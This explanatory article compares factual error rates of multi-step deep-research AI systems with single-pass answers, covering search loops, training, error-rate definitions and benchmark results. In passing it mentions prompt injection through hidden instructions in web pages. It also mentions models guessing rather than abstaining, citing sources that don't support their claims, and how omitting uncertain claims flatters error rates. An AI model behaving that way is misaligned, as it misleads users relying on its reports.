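# Do deep-research AI systems make fewer factual errors? Multi-step search and synthesis compared with single-pass answers

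## How a deep-research system gets from a question to a report

A deep-research system is a language-model system that runs many rounds of planning, searching and reading before it writes a cited report. OpenAI released the best-known one, Deep Research, to paying ChatGPT users in February 2025. Google, Anthropic, Perplexity, xAI and several Chinese companies offer similar products. The user types a question, waits a few minutes to an hour, and gets several pages with links to sources.

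Part of the appeal of deep-research systems is accuracy. In its *Deep Research System Card* (2025), which covers the product's risks and the tests for them, OpenAI writes that heavy reliance on online search should reduce false statements. But looking things up takes dozens of steps, nearly all carried out by a language model, and some of those steps can add errors that a model answering from memory would never make.

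### Answering from memory

In single-pass generation, a language model writes its answer in one go, without search. The model has learned by predicting the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing, and it stores what it learned as billions of numbers, called weights, rather than as separate facts with sources. A fact repeated in thousands of documents leaves a strong trace in the weights, but the publication year of an obscure paper may leave hardly any. If a sentence calls for that year, the model will usually produce one anyway, and an invented year looks just like a remembered one. The weights also hold no information about events after the training data ends.

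Later training can encourage guessing. If a right answer scores one point while a wrong answer and an "I don't know" both score zero, a guess never scores lower than "I don't know" and sometimes scores higher. Models differ a lot in how readily they abstain, meaning that they decline to answer or admit that a search found nothing. On BBQ, a test of social bias in which some questions omit the information needed to answer them, OpenAI found Deep Research much less likely to pick "unknown" than its earlier models GPT-4o and o1. This suggests that training a model to browse does not teach it when to abstain.

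Search also adds a second standard for judging a claim. A claim that is false is a factual error, and a claim that lacks backing in the evidence the system retrieved is an unsupported claim. A claim can have one of these faults without the other. For example, *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025), which describes the Chinese AI company StepFun's own research agent, gives o3-mini as the model behind OpenAI's product. According to OpenAI, an early version of the larger o3 did the research and o3-mini only summarized its reasoning, which may be the source of the mix-up. A checker who only compares sentences with their cited pages would pass a deep-research system that repeated StepFun's error and linked to its report, but would fail one that correctly named o3 and linked to a page that never mentions the model.

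"Hallucination" here means a false or unsupported claim stated as fact, but researchers do not use the word consistently. In the system card, OpenAI applies it to factually incorrect output. OpenAI also uses it for cases where outside testers noticed the model's reasoning referring to tools and abilities it did not have.

### One question, three ways

OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025), the launch announcement, includes a worked example with a log of the steps behind it. A researcher who wants to measure how plastics absorb mixtures of gases asks how mixed-gas sorption (uptake) differs from pure-gas sorption in glassy polymers, how the "dual-mode" model predicts it, and what makes accurate prediction hard. For a single gas at pressure $p$, the model gives the concentration absorbed as

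$$C(p) = k_D\,p + \frac{C_H'\,b\,p}{1 + b\,p}$$

The first term is gas dissolving in the polymer in proportion to pressure. The second is gas filling microscopic holes, of which there is a limited supply; $C_H'$ measures their capacity and $b$ the gas's affinity for them. In a mixture, all the gases compete for the same holes, so every gas's pressure enters the denominator for gas $i$:

$$C_i = k_{D,i}\,p_i + \frac{C_{H,i}'\,b_i\,p_i}{1 + \sum_j b_j\,p_j}$$

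A single-pass answer would probably get the equations right, because they are textbook material that models learn well in training. It would be more likely to get specifics wrong, such as which study found what, for which polymer and at what pressure. A search-augmented answer, written after one or a few searches, could copy the equations from the page or two it retrieved. Whether it addressed the harder part of the question would depend on what the first few results contained.

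OpenAI shows neither of these for the gas question, but it does compare GPT-4o with Deep Research on a question about smartphone markets in twenty countries. GPT-4o first warned that the data were limited, then offered general insights. Deep Research began a table with four statistics for each country, which would come to eighty figures. The table is far more useful than GPT-4o's general answer, but it also gives Deep Research many more chances to be wrong.

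### The loop, step by step

Google's developer guide, *Gemini Deep Research agent*, summarizes an ordinary model's process as "Generate -> Output" and the research agent's as "Plan -> Search -> Read -> Iterate -> Output". Google estimates that a typical task uses about 80 search queries and about 250,000 tokens (word fragments) of input. For the heavier version, Deep Research Max, it estimates up to 160 queries and 900,000 input tokens.

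*Towards Verifiable Multimodal Deep Research* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes the process more exactly. At step $t$ the system holds the question $q$, a working file $\mathcal{M}_t$ of plans, evidence and citations, and the history so far. The model writes its reasoning $z_t$, makes a tool call $a_t$ such as a search, and receives an observation $o_t$, which updates the file. The sequence of these triples is the trajectory, $\tau$. For the gas question, OpenAI's published log shows nine searches and seventeen browsing actions. ChatGPT displays a summary of the model's reasoning, so the log is a rough guide to what happened.

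The system first has to interpret the request. The researcher had asked for "open-source information as of October 1, 2024", though "open-source" normally describes software. According to the log, the system took this to mean open-access, which is surely what the researcher meant, and chose an article from the open-access publisher MDPI partly for that reason. A misreading at this point would have misdirected every later step, and a correction here wastes the least work. According to OpenAI's help page *Deep research in ChatGPT*, the product may now ask clarifying questions, and it proposes a plan that the user can edit before the research starts.

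No plan is visible at the start of the 2025 log, and an outline of sections appears only near the end. PTAH, Zhang and colleagues' system, first writes a plan with goals and expected types of evidence for each section. Anything missing from such a plan tends to be missing from the report too. Later checks may not catch the omission, because PTAH checks the collected evidence against the planned goals.

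The system then writes search queries. At one point in the log, it relates the phrase "extended dual mode equation mixture" to equations for superconducting cables. The finished answer doesn't mention cables, so this did no harm. A query with a false premise is more dangerous, because it can return pages that share the premise.

Search gets its main advantage from opening pages, because the model can then read text that contradicts what it would have produced from its weights. In the gas log, this step ran into several problems. Two equations seemed to be images that the system could not read as text. A university repository looked unlikely to display properly, so the system used a snippet from the search results instead. The system also identified a result on a government server as probably the same MDPI article it had already found. Counting one paper twice can make a claim look independently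 confirmed. Sources may also be poor, and OpenAI conceded at launch that the system could struggle to tell authoritative information from rumor. Some web pages contain hidden instructions, known as a "prompt injection", and a model that follows them can give a wrong answer to a factual question. A model working from memory avoids this risk because it doesn't open pages.

From then on, the system works from its notes instead of the pages, and qualifications are easily lost. For example, one log entry concerns carbon dioxide and methane in a particular polymer, 6FDA-mPDA, but the corresponding sentence in the finished answer is about CO₂/CH₄ mixtures in general and doesn't name the polymer. The generalization may be fine, since gases compete for holes in other materials too and the system had read other sources, but a reader cannot tell from the sentence whether it is.

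A deep-research system can change what it searches for based on what it finds, and this improved the answer to the gas question. Partway through the log, the system notes that the model's parameters are not unique. Different combinations of $k_D$, $C_H'$ and $b$ can fit the same pure-gas data about equally well and still predict quite different behavior for mixtures. That became one of the main warnings in the answer. A system that stopped after its first good article might have presented the equations with too much confidence. The system usually determines when to stop. Google's agent sets how much it searches and reads, up to a limit of 60 minutes. On OpenAI's internal expert-level tasks, the pass rate rose with the number of tool calls allowed, so stopping early makes failure more likely.

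When the model writes the report, it can again draw on what it learned in training. In Zhang and colleagues' notation, the report is a sample, $r \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid q, \mathcal{M}_T, \tau)$. The model, with its weights $\theta$, produces likely text given the question $q$, the file $\mathcal{M}_T$ and the history $\tau$. The evidence makes some sentences much more probable than others, but the formula doesn't restrict the report to what the evidence contains. For example, the gas answer ends by mentioning "non-equilibrium lattice fluid" models as an alternative. Researchers do use these models. They don't appear in the log, though one of the pages may well have discussed them. A reader can't tell from the sentence alone whether it is well supported or came straight from the weights.

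The system adds citations last. Looking for a source to support a sentence is a final chance to discover that none exists, but it can also lead to misattribution, where the system cites a page that covers the right topic but doesn't support the claim.

The system can remove an error when it reads a contradicting page, revises its plan, or looks for a citation, and a person can remove one by intervening. A new error can enter at any step, and later steps may then build on it (propagation). Zhang and colleagues argue that this happens in pipelines without checks at each stage, where early noise accumulates until the final text is unreliable. Finding out whether the loop removes more errors than it adds requires measurement, and the answer could easily differ between a short factual question and a twenty-page market study.

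### What the training rewards

According to the system card, OpenAI trained its deep-research model using new browsing datasets and reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, a grader scores the result, and training makes the choices that led to high scores more likely. The model learned to search, click, scroll, interpret files, run Python code for calculations, and reason across many websites. It also learned to backtrack, according to the launch announcement.

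Some of the tasks had a known correct answer, which allowed automatic grading. Others were open-ended and came with a rubric, a written list of what a good response should contain. In both cases, another model graded the response, reasoning step by step before giving a mark.

How training tasks are scored can affect factual errors. When a task has a known answer, only the final answer is scored, so a mistaken note along the way doesn't lower the score if that answer is right. For tasks graded with a rubric, the score depends on what the rubric lists. OpenAI's account of the training includes no sample rubric, so outsiders cannot tell whether one false sentence in a long report lost the model any points, or whether the grader opened the cited pages.

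StepFun discloses more about how it trained its own model. To teach self-correction, it had an expert-level model attempt search questions with known answers. When the result was wrong, StepFun prompted the model to reflect on the failure and try again, up to three times. It kept the attempts that eventually succeeded and removed phrases such as "according to user hints" so that the correction would look spontaneous. The method is clever, but it relied on an answer key to detect errors, and there is no answer key for a customer's new question. StepFun also trained the model on pairs of questions and professional reports, leaving out the search process. This teaches the form of an expert report, including how to cite data, separately from how to find the evidence.

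### One agent or several

In the simpler of two common designs, a single model runs the whole loop. StepFun built its system this way and argues that developers should train the model itself to plan and check, because hard-coding a workflow produces a complicated system that may still not go deep enough in specialized fields. StepFun classifies OpenAI's product as hard-coded, but OpenAI describes a model trained end to end to plan and carry out its research, which fits the single-model design better.

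The other design, used by Anthropic's Claude Research, gives separate roles to several agents, which are models that use tools in a loop. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, a lead agent devises a strategy and launches sub-agents that search in parallel. The programmer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's explanation that each sub-agent explores one aspect of the question in its own context window (the text a model can take in at once) and condenses what matters for the lead agent. ZenML's *Building production multi agent research systems with Claude*, a software vendor's summary, adds that after the research is over, a separate citation agent goes through the report and the documents to find where citations belong. Both features could either reduce errors or add them. Condensing keeps the lead agent from having to process too much text, but it adds another retelling between the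 web page and the report. A dedicated citation agent can give each claim proper attention, but it has to find sources for sentences that have already been written.

To limit accumulating noise, PTAH adds a verifier that can send a plan or a package of evidence back for more work before the next stage begins. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, however, Qwen3-32B served as planner, researcher and verifier. A model checking its own output may catch an occasional mistake, but it is less likely to catch an error that comes from its weights.

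### What runs these products in late 2026

The main commercial rivals to OpenAI's product are Gemini Deep Research, Claude Research, Perplexity Deep Research and xAI's Grok. Moonshot's Kimi-Researcher, Alibaba's Tongyi DeepResearch and StepFun's system come from China. Open-source frameworks include LangChain's Open Deep Research.

Deep-research products have kept their names while the models behind them have changed. OpenAI's product started on an early version of o3. In April 2025 OpenAI added a lighter version based on o4-mini and switched users to it automatically once they had used up their allowance, so two reports from the same account in the same month could come from different models. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Deep Research now runs on GPT-5.2* reported the next model change, which came with a redesign in February 2026. OpenAI's current help page refers only to "the latest models"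 and lets users pick an older one. Haas and Tadepalli (2026), in *Deep Research Max*, announced two Google agents in April built with Gemini 3.1 Pro, on the same infrastructure that supports research features in the Gemini app, NotebookLM and Google Search. Google's developer guide still listed those April versions at the start of November. However, its sample code for asking a follow-up question about a finished report calls a Gemini 4 model, so a reader who asks for more detail may get it from a different model than the one that did the research.

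Ordinary chat has become more like research. In October 2026, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, GPT-6 became able to start answering while still using tools and to add findings as they came in. Readers may therefore see the first paragraphs before the model has found the evidence, so the process is neither single-pass generation nor research followed by writing. Nine days later, GPT-6 Pro gained the ability to run several agents in parallel on parts of one task, which looks a lot like the design of Claude Research. OpenAI still advises using search for quick facts and deep research for thoroughness. Neither October entry gives the share of ordinary answers that involve a search, and a GPT-6 answer may involve anything from pure recall to a small research project. A test result for "GPT-6" therefore means little as a baseline unless the testers record whether search was on.

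## Deciding what counts as an error and what to compare with

According to OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), when GPT-5.2 Thinking could browse, fewer than 1% of its claims were wrong in each of five subject areas, including law and finance. In *Cited but Not Verified* (2026), Onweller, Lumer and colleagues ran GPT-5.2 as a research agent and found that about 41% of its cited claims were not supported by the cited page.

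Both figures could be right. OpenAI had a grading model search the web for evidence that a claim was false. Onweller and colleagues had a grading model compare each claim with its cited page, and they failed any claim that the page contradicted, left out or left uncertain. The questions also differed. OpenAI used prompts typical of ChatGPT conversations, while Onweller and colleagues took 130 queries from research benchmarks. An evaluator must first decide what counts as an error, what to divide the number of errors by and what to compare deep research with, and each choice can change whether deep research appears to make fewer errors.

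### What goes in the numerator

A single-pass answer retrieves no evidence, so every claim in it is unsupported by definition. Counting unsupported claims therefore decides the comparison in advance, and only counting factual errors is fair to both kinds of system. Support is still worth measuring when both systems search. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026), which tests search-augmented answers to legal questions, counts a claim as a hallucination if the evidence contradicts it or fails to support it, but treats contradicted claims as more severe.

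Counting only major errors can lower the reported error rate a lot. In OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the per-claim rate includes minor and major errors, but the per-response rate covers only major ones. OpenAI's accompanying chart, *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, shows an error rate of 4.5% per claim for gpt-5-thinking, with about 7.5 claims per response. If errors occurred independently, about 29% of responses would contain at least one. OpenAI reports major errors in 4.8% of responses, which is probably far below the share with any error.

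### What to divide by

Suppose a system receives $N$ short questions, answers $C$ correctly and $W$ wrongly, and abstains on the rest. Two error rates are in common use:

$$E_{\text{all}} = \frac{W}{N} \qquad\qquad E_{\text{attempted}} = \frac{W}{C + W}$$

$E_{\text{all}}$ is the chance that a question gets a false answer. $E_{\text{attempted}}$ is the chance that an answer, once given, is false. A model asked 100 questions might get 40 right and 20 wrong from memory, and abstain on 40. With search, it might get 70 right and 25 wrong, and abstain on 5. Search would then raise $E_{\text{all}}$ from 20% to 25% but lower $E_{\text{attempted}}$ from 33% to 26%, and a company could truthfully advertise either result.

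OpenAI's results on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, show the same reversal between two models answering without the web. The small model gpt-5-thinking-nano has a hallucination rate of 31%, and the much larger o3 has 46%. OpenAI doesn't state the denominator. If it is all questions, nano abstained on 58% of them and got 74% of its attempts wrong, while o3 attempted nearly every question and got 46% wrong. PersonQA, OpenAI's test of facts about people, needs the same correction for abstentions.

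Long reports need different formulas, because one report can be right in a hundred places and wrong in three. If report $i$ contains $n_i$ checked claims, of which $w_i$ are wrong, then for $M$ reports:

$$E_{\text{claim}} = \frac{\sum_i w_i}{\sum_i n_i} \qquad\qquad E_{\text{report}} = \frac{\text{number of reports with } w_i \geq 1}{M}$$

Pooling claims this way gives long reports more weight. If one report has 5 errors in 10 claims and another has 5 in 190, the pooled error rate is 5%, while the average of the two reports' rates is 26%. Studies use both methods, so a "claim-level error rate" is hard to interpret without knowing which one the evaluator chose.

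### Ten claims against 150

If each claim has the same chance $e$ of being wrong, and errors are independent, a report with $n$ claims has $ne$ expected errors and a $(1-e)^n$ chance of having none.

Suppose a single-pass answer makes 10 claims with a 10% error rate, and a deep-research report on the same question makes 150 claims with a 2% error rate. The short answer has 1 expected error and a 35% chance of none ($0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$). The report has 3 expected errors and only about a 5% chance of none ($0.98^{150} \approx 0.05$). The report's error rate per claim is one-fifth of the short answer's, but the report is much less likely to be free of errors. To match the short answer's 35%, its error rate would have to fall to about 0.7%.

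The measure that matters depends on how the reader uses the report. Someone who looks up one figure has a 2% chance of getting a wrong one, assuming the figures people look up are wrong no more often than the report's other claims, but someone who sends the whole report to a client under their own name will almost certainly pass on at least one error.

The assumption that errors are independent is a strong one, though. Suppose the 150 claims come from 50 pages, three from each, and the system misreads 2% of pages and gets all three claims wrong when it does. The error rate per claim is still 2% and the expected number of errors is still 3, but the chance of an error-free report rises to 36% ($0.98^{50}$), slightly better than the short answer's. Reports that do contain errors have nearly five on average, instead of just over three. Clustering also makes small studies less certain than they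 look, because 150 claims from one report carry less information than 150 from separate reports.

The evidence on whether hallucinations cluster within responses is mixed. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) was a small test of three tools answering questions about a fixed set of documents. Hallucinations, which could include claims absent from the documents, appeared in 12 of 40 responses. Gemini's 16 hallucinations were all in four of its 10 responses, leaving six clean, whereas random spread would have left about two clean. ChatGPT's hallucinations were spread about as chance would predict. With only 10 to 15 responses per tool, neither pattern is reliable. In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, isolated unsupported claims were more common than answers that were wrong throughout. On European data protection law, one system had hallucinations in 9.5% of its claims and 48.3% of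 its answers.

Errors could also become more frequent as a text goes on, if later sentences build on earlier mistakes. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026) cites earlier work that found such a rise, but reports no systematic increase in its own data, where outputs ranged from fewer than six claims to dozens. This result is little help in judging whether errors spread during the research itself, since a mistaken note can affect the first sentence of a report as easily as the last.

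### When a better model makes more claims

A model's individual claims can become more accurate while its responses contain errors almost as often. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) compares GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.4 on conversations that users of earlier models had flagged for factual errors. GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct, but its responses contained an error only 3% less often. OpenAI attributes this difference to GPT-5.5's tendency to make more claims per response.

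Read literally, "23% more likely to be correct" means that at most 81% of GPT-5.4's claims were correct on these prompts, since 1.23 times any higher figure would exceed 100%. That is possible for prompts chosen because models had failed on them. OpenAI may instead have meant 23% less likely to be false, which is how it worded its previous comparison, between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2. *Introducing GPT-5.4* reports that GPT-5.4's claims were 33% less likely to be false than GPT-5.2's, and its responses 18% less likely to contain any error.

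On that second reading, a few extra claims per answer would be enough to produce the GPT-5.5 result. If errors are independent, a model that went from 20 claims at a 5% error rate to 25 claims at 3.85% would show almost exactly these changes. The increase in claims from a chat answer to a deep-research report is far larger than that.

Testing on prompts that older models are known to have failed gives a new model an advantage, because it may fail on different questions that nobody has flagged yet. OpenAI warns that such prompts also overstate how often its models make errors in ordinary use. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reports the share of claims with an error and the share of responses with at least one. A month later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) instead reports whether a response contained any error and whether it repeated the one the user had flagged. Without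 a per-claim rate, a reader can't tell how much of a change in the share of responses with errors comes from accuracy and how much from response length.

### What to compare with

A buyer can choose between a deep-research product and a single-pass model by comparing them directly. But that comparison doesn't show that the extra steps caused the difference in error rates, because at least six things change at once. To isolate the effect of one, an evaluator has to hold the others fixed.

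| What differs | Comparison that would isolate it |
|---|---|
| Base model | Run different models in the same research loop, with the same tools and limits |
| Search access | Run one model on the same questions with search on and off |
| Length of reasoning | Give one model a fixed set of pages and vary how long it may reason |
| Number of search rounds | Keep the model and tools, and allow exactly one round, then two, then more |
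| Training | Put the same model into the same loop before and after its research training |
| Length of output | Ask for the same number of claims, or grade only answers to a fixed list of sub-questions |

The base model alone can make a large difference. With the same queries and agent instructions, Onweller and colleagues found that cited pages supported 39% of GPT-5 Mini's claims and 77% of Claude Opus 4.5's. A difference between one company's research product and another's chat model could easily come from the base models rather than from multi-step search.

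OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* (2025) makes the right kind of comparison for search access by testing the same model with and without it. Search cut the share of GPT-5.2 Thinking's ChatGPT answers that had errors from 12.0% to 6.1%. For GPT-5.1 Thinking, it cut the share from 12.7% to 8.8%. The newer model was only slightly better without search but clearly better with it, so an evaluator can't measure the effect of search on one model and assume it is the same for others. These were ordinary ChatGPT answers graded by other models, and the results might differ for long reports.

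The difference between two models can also depend on the reasoning setting, so a test at one setting may exaggerate or hide it. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol was especially large at very low reasoning settings.

The number of search rounds is closest to what people mean by "deep" research, and several studies have tried to isolate its effect. In *Rethinking Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (2026), an agent performs exactly one, two or three searches, receives five passages from each, and writes an answer after every round. *When Your Agent Opens the Chat App* (2026) compares an agent that can search old chat logs repeatedly for facts with a version that writes its own first query but cannot search again. The repeated-search agent was 8.5 percentage points more accurate on the shorter archives and 20.4 points more accurate on the longer ones. However, the longer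 set had only 15 questions, and the one-search version also could not save notes, so the additional searches may not explain the whole difference.

More rounds can also make results worse. *Adaptive Information Control for Search-Augmented LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that a trained search agent became less accurate when forced to continue past its chosen stopping point, and substantially less accurate when its last search was removed. When Onweller and colleagues raised the cap on tool calls from 2 to 150, they found a much steeper decline in the share of claims that the cited page supported, from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6.

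This doesn't contradict the chat-log result, because the two studies count different errors. More searching could help a system find the right answer while making it harder to keep track of which page each fact came from. Output length may also explain part of the decline. A higher cap can produce a longer report, and Onweller and colleagues apply a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it. A single link at the end of a long passage can therefore produce many failures.

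Length affects accuracy even when nothing else changes. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025), the share of correct claims in a model's biographies fell from about 94.5% at 100 words to 90.5% at around 500. In *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026), a prompt asking for a particular length and structure, with a limit of 256 tokens, cut one model's hallucination rate from 83.6% to 12.3%. Adjusting for length can also reverse a ranking. On HealthBench, a test that scores health answers against rubrics, GPT-5.1 scored 64.2 and GPT-5 scored 63.1, but GPT-5.1's answers were much longer. After OpenAI adjusted for length, GPT-5.1 scored 50.9 and GPT-5 scored 57.7.

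So the invented example above is unfair to deep research in one respect. If the single-pass model also had to write 150 claims, it would make 15 errors even if its error rate stayed at 10%, and the rate would probably rise. Deep research would then do better on every measure.

A good study would move from a single-pass answer to a deep-research system one step at a time. It would first allow more reasoning, then add one search, then further rounds of search, and finally use a model trained for research, keeping the output length fixed throughout. Each version would answer the same questions several times within the same week, because the web changes. Graders would not know which version wrote each answer, though they may still grade long reports unreliably. Outside researchers can make most of these comparisons, but they usually can't isolate the effect of research training in a commercial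 product, because companies rarely release the same model without it.

### Why omission escapes all of these rates

Every formula above counts wrong statements. A fact the system leaves out appears in neither the numerator nor the denominator, so a system can improve its score by deleting every claim it is unsure of, including the true ones.

Suppose OpenAI's answer about gases in polymers had left out its warning that the dual-mode parameters are not unique. Every remaining sentence could still be true and well cited, which would give the answer an error rate of zero, but a researcher who relied on it could waste months.

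A model's error rate can fall while it also makes fewer correct claims. gpt-5-main had a lower error rate per claim than GPT-4o (9.6% against 12.9%) and fewer responses with a major error. It also made fewer correct claims per response (5.9 against 6.8), according to OpenAI's chart. The missing claims may have been padding, or they may have included something the user needed. A count of correct claims can't distinguish these cases, because it gives trivial and crucial facts the same weight.

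To measure omission, an evaluator has to list what a good answer should contain before seeing the reports, then check how much of the list each report covers. Experts can disagree about what belongs on the list. To find out why something is missing, the evaluator also needs the system's trajectory, because the system may never have found the fact or may have read it and left it out.

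## Testing with short factual questions

Errors are much easier to count when each question has one short, checkable answer. Each answer contains a single claim, so the error rate per claim equals the error rate per answer. A system that can't find the fact has to abstain or guess, and the score reflects both. Grading only requires comparing the answer with a key.

OpenAI has run closely related models on the same short factual questions without search, with search, and with a longer research process, so we can roughly estimate how much search and the longer process each contribute to accuracy. However, a good score on these questions doesn't show that a system can write an accurate long report.

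### PersonQA at the launch of Deep Research

In the Deep Research system card, OpenAI measured hallucination with PersonQA, which covers 18 categories of facts. Accuracy is the share of questions a model answered correctly, and the hallucination rate is the share it answered incorrectly.

| System | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Unanswered | Errors among attempted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
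| GPT-4o | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 38% |
| o1 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 27% |
| o3-mini | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.63 | 41% |
| Deep Research | 0.86 | 0.13 | 0.01 | 13% |

The last two columns are calculated from OpenAI's figures, assuming that every response not counted as right or wrong was an abstention. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes PersonQA accuracy as measured "on attempted answers", but attempted answers can't be the denominator in this table, because the rates of right and wrong answers don't add up to 1.

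Deep Research's hallucination rate was only slightly lower than that of o3-mini, a small model that left almost two-thirds of the questions unanswered. But among the questions each model attempted, Deep Research's error rate was about a third of o3-mini's. Out of every 100 questions, Deep Research answered 31 more correctly than o1 and 7 fewer incorrectly. Most of the gain in correct answers therefore came from questions that o1 had declined to answer.

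Deep Research was also less likely to abstain when it didn't have the right answer. Of the 14 questions in every hundred that it failed to get right, it answered 13 (93%) wrongly. Although o1 failed on many more questions, it gave a wrong answer to only 44% of those and abstained on the rest.

The 13% is probably too high, because OpenAI looked at the errors and found that some of the answers were correct and the answer key was out of date. For example, Deep Research might list a well-known person's child who was born after the key was written. An outdated key mostly penalizes systems that read recent web pages, because a model answering from memory is more likely to give the old answer. The real gap between Deep Research and the other models is therefore probably larger than the table shows. OpenAI doesn't say how many answers in the key were outdated.

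None of this isolates search, because Deep Research also had a newer model than o1 and special training for research.

### The same model with search on and off

OpenAI's o3 allows a much better comparison, because OpenAI has published results for it with and without browsing. The PersonQA results without browsing come from the o3 system card, published in April 2025. The results with browsing come from the ChatGPT agent card, published three months later. Both cards also cover SimpleQA, which has about four thousand questions, but the SimpleQA figures without browsing below come from OpenAI's more recent GPT-5 card.

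| Test of o3 | Right | Wrong | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA, no browsing | 59% | 33% | 8% |
| PersonQA, browsing | 96.6% | 2.4% | 1.0% |
| SimpleQA, no browsing | 54% | 46% | 0% |
| SimpleQA, browsing | 95.4% | 4.6% | 0% |

Search cut the share of wrong answers by a factor of 14 on PersonQA and 10 on SimpleQA. On SimpleQA, o3 attempted nearly every question with and without search, so the drop came from answering more questions correctly, not from declining more of them.

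These figures show only the net effect of search. Out of 1,000 SimpleQA questions, o3 got about 460 wrong from memory and 46 wrong with browsing. Some of those 46 may be questions that it would have answered correctly from memory but got wrong after reading a bad web page. Only question-by-question results could show how many errors search introduced. But even if all 46 were new, search would have removed about ten times as many errors as it added.

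OpenAI ran these tests months apart and updates its models between tests, which weakens the comparison. Scores for the same model can also differ between cards for no obvious reason. The PersonQA hallucination rate for o1 is 0.20 in the Deep Research card and 0.16 in the o3 card, while its accuracy is 0.55 in the first and 0.47 in the second. Differences of a few points between cards therefore mean little, but a fall from 33% to 2.4% is far too large to explain this way.

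A browsing model might also find the test's answers online. In the agent card, OpenAI raises this problem, which it calls contamination, about its tests of dangerous capabilities. It could affect SimpleQA too, because its questions and answers are public. But PersonQA is an internal test, and search helped o3 even more there, so leaked answers are unlikely to be the main reason for the improvement.

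The choice of questions is a more serious limitation. Wei and colleagues, who introduced SimpleQA in *Measuring Short-Form Factuality in Large Language Models* (2024), had question writers try each question on OpenAI models and keep it only if at least one attempt failed. The writers also had to supply a web page that supported the answer. SimpleQA's questions are therefore ones that models tend to get wrong from memory and that the web can answer, which is close to the best possible case for search.

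The o3 results also make the original 13% for Deep Research harder to interpret. Deep Research ran on an early version of o3, yet it got more than five times as many PersonQA questions wrong as o3 with ordinary browsing five months later. Outdated answers in the key could explain this gap only if OpenAI fixed them in between, because otherwise o3 would have lost marks for many of the same up-to-date answers. Alternatively, the later o3 may have been better at looking people up. Either way, the 13% is a poor guide to the error rate of a current deep-research product.

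### Where search helps less

Search makes a smaller difference on questions that OpenAI did not select for being hard to answer from memory. On ordinary ChatGPT prompts, as described earlier, it roughly halved the share of GPT-5.2 Thinking's answers that contained errors, which is far less than a tenfold reduction. A model with search available may not use it on every prompt, and many errors in ordinary answers concern explanations or advice that no single web page would settle.

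The GPT-5 system card includes another test with browsing on and off. OpenAI used prompts from two public sets: FActScore, which asks for biographies of notable people, and LongFact, which asks for detailed answers about particular objects or broad concepts. These answers are longer than a name or a date, but OpenAI checked each factual claim in them. One copy of o3 listed the claims, and another used a browser to mark each one true, false or unsure. GPT-5's thinking model made less than a fifth as many errors as o3 in both browsing settings, so its advantage over o3 did not depend on browsing.

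Search reduces errors more on some subjects than others, according to figures OpenAI published when it launched GPT-5. On FActScore's biographies, about 24% of o3's claims were wrong without tools and about 6% with browsing. On LongFact's broad concepts, browsing lowered the error rate only from about 5% to 4.5%. GPT-5 showed the same pattern with lower error rates. Biographies contain many details that few documents mention, and models are least likely to remember such details.

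*HalluHard* (2026), by Fan, Delsad and colleagues, is a harder test. Each of its 950 opening questions, which cover court cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming, starts a conversation with several turns. Models have to cite a source for each factual statement. A grading system searches for the source, opens it where possible, including PDFs, and checks whether it supports the statement. Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, had the best result, with a hallucination rate of about 60% without web search and about 30% with it.

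HalluHard also counts unsupported claims, so these rates don't mean that 30% of what the model wrote was false. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to a model without search, which has to cite references from memory. Even so, many errors remained with search. Fan, Delsad and colleagues found that models with search still often cited real sources that didn't support their claims.

Search therefore removes most errors when a question has one answer that a page states plainly and the model is unlikely to remember. It removes fewer when the model already knows the subject well or has to interpret what it finds.

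### Longer reasoning without search

Deep-research systems also reason for much longer than an ordinary chat model. Reasoning alone avoids the cost of a web search and exposure to bad pages, but it can't recover a birth date that the weights don't contain. At best, it lets the model compare possible answers, rule out one that contradicts other information in its weights, or abstain when it would otherwise guess.

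OpenAI's SimpleQA results suggest that reasoning without web access reduces errors only slightly. The fast model gpt-5-main got 46% of questions right and 47% wrong, while gpt-5-thinking, which reasons before it answers, got 55% right and 40% wrong. Among attempted answers, the error rate was about 51% for gpt-5-main and 42% for gpt-5-thinking. The two models also differ in other ways, so reasoning may not explain the whole gap. Giving o3 a browser reduced its error rate on the same test by 90%.

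In a more controlled study, *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025), Zhao, Hooi and Ng gave reasoning models two sets of knowledge questions, including SimpleQA questions, and varied how long each model reasoned. Longer reasoning did not consistently make the models more accurate, and in many cases it increased hallucination. When hallucination fell, it was often because the model abstained more, not because its recall improved. Other models used the extra time to attempt questions they had previously left unanswered, and often got them wrong. Some reasoning traces showed a kind of confirmation bias, in which the model made a guess and then assembled reasons to support it. Models still did better with reasoning than without it, but making the reasoning longer mostly brought no further gains.

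The difference between o1 and o3 on PersonQA looks similar. The o3 system card reports that, without browsing, o1 answered 47% of questions correctly and 16% incorrectly, compared with 59% and 33% for o3. OpenAI attributed this to o3 making more claims overall, which produces more correct claims and more incorrect ones. Per hundred questions, o3 gave 29 more answers than o1, and more of that increase came from wrong answers (17) than from right ones (12).

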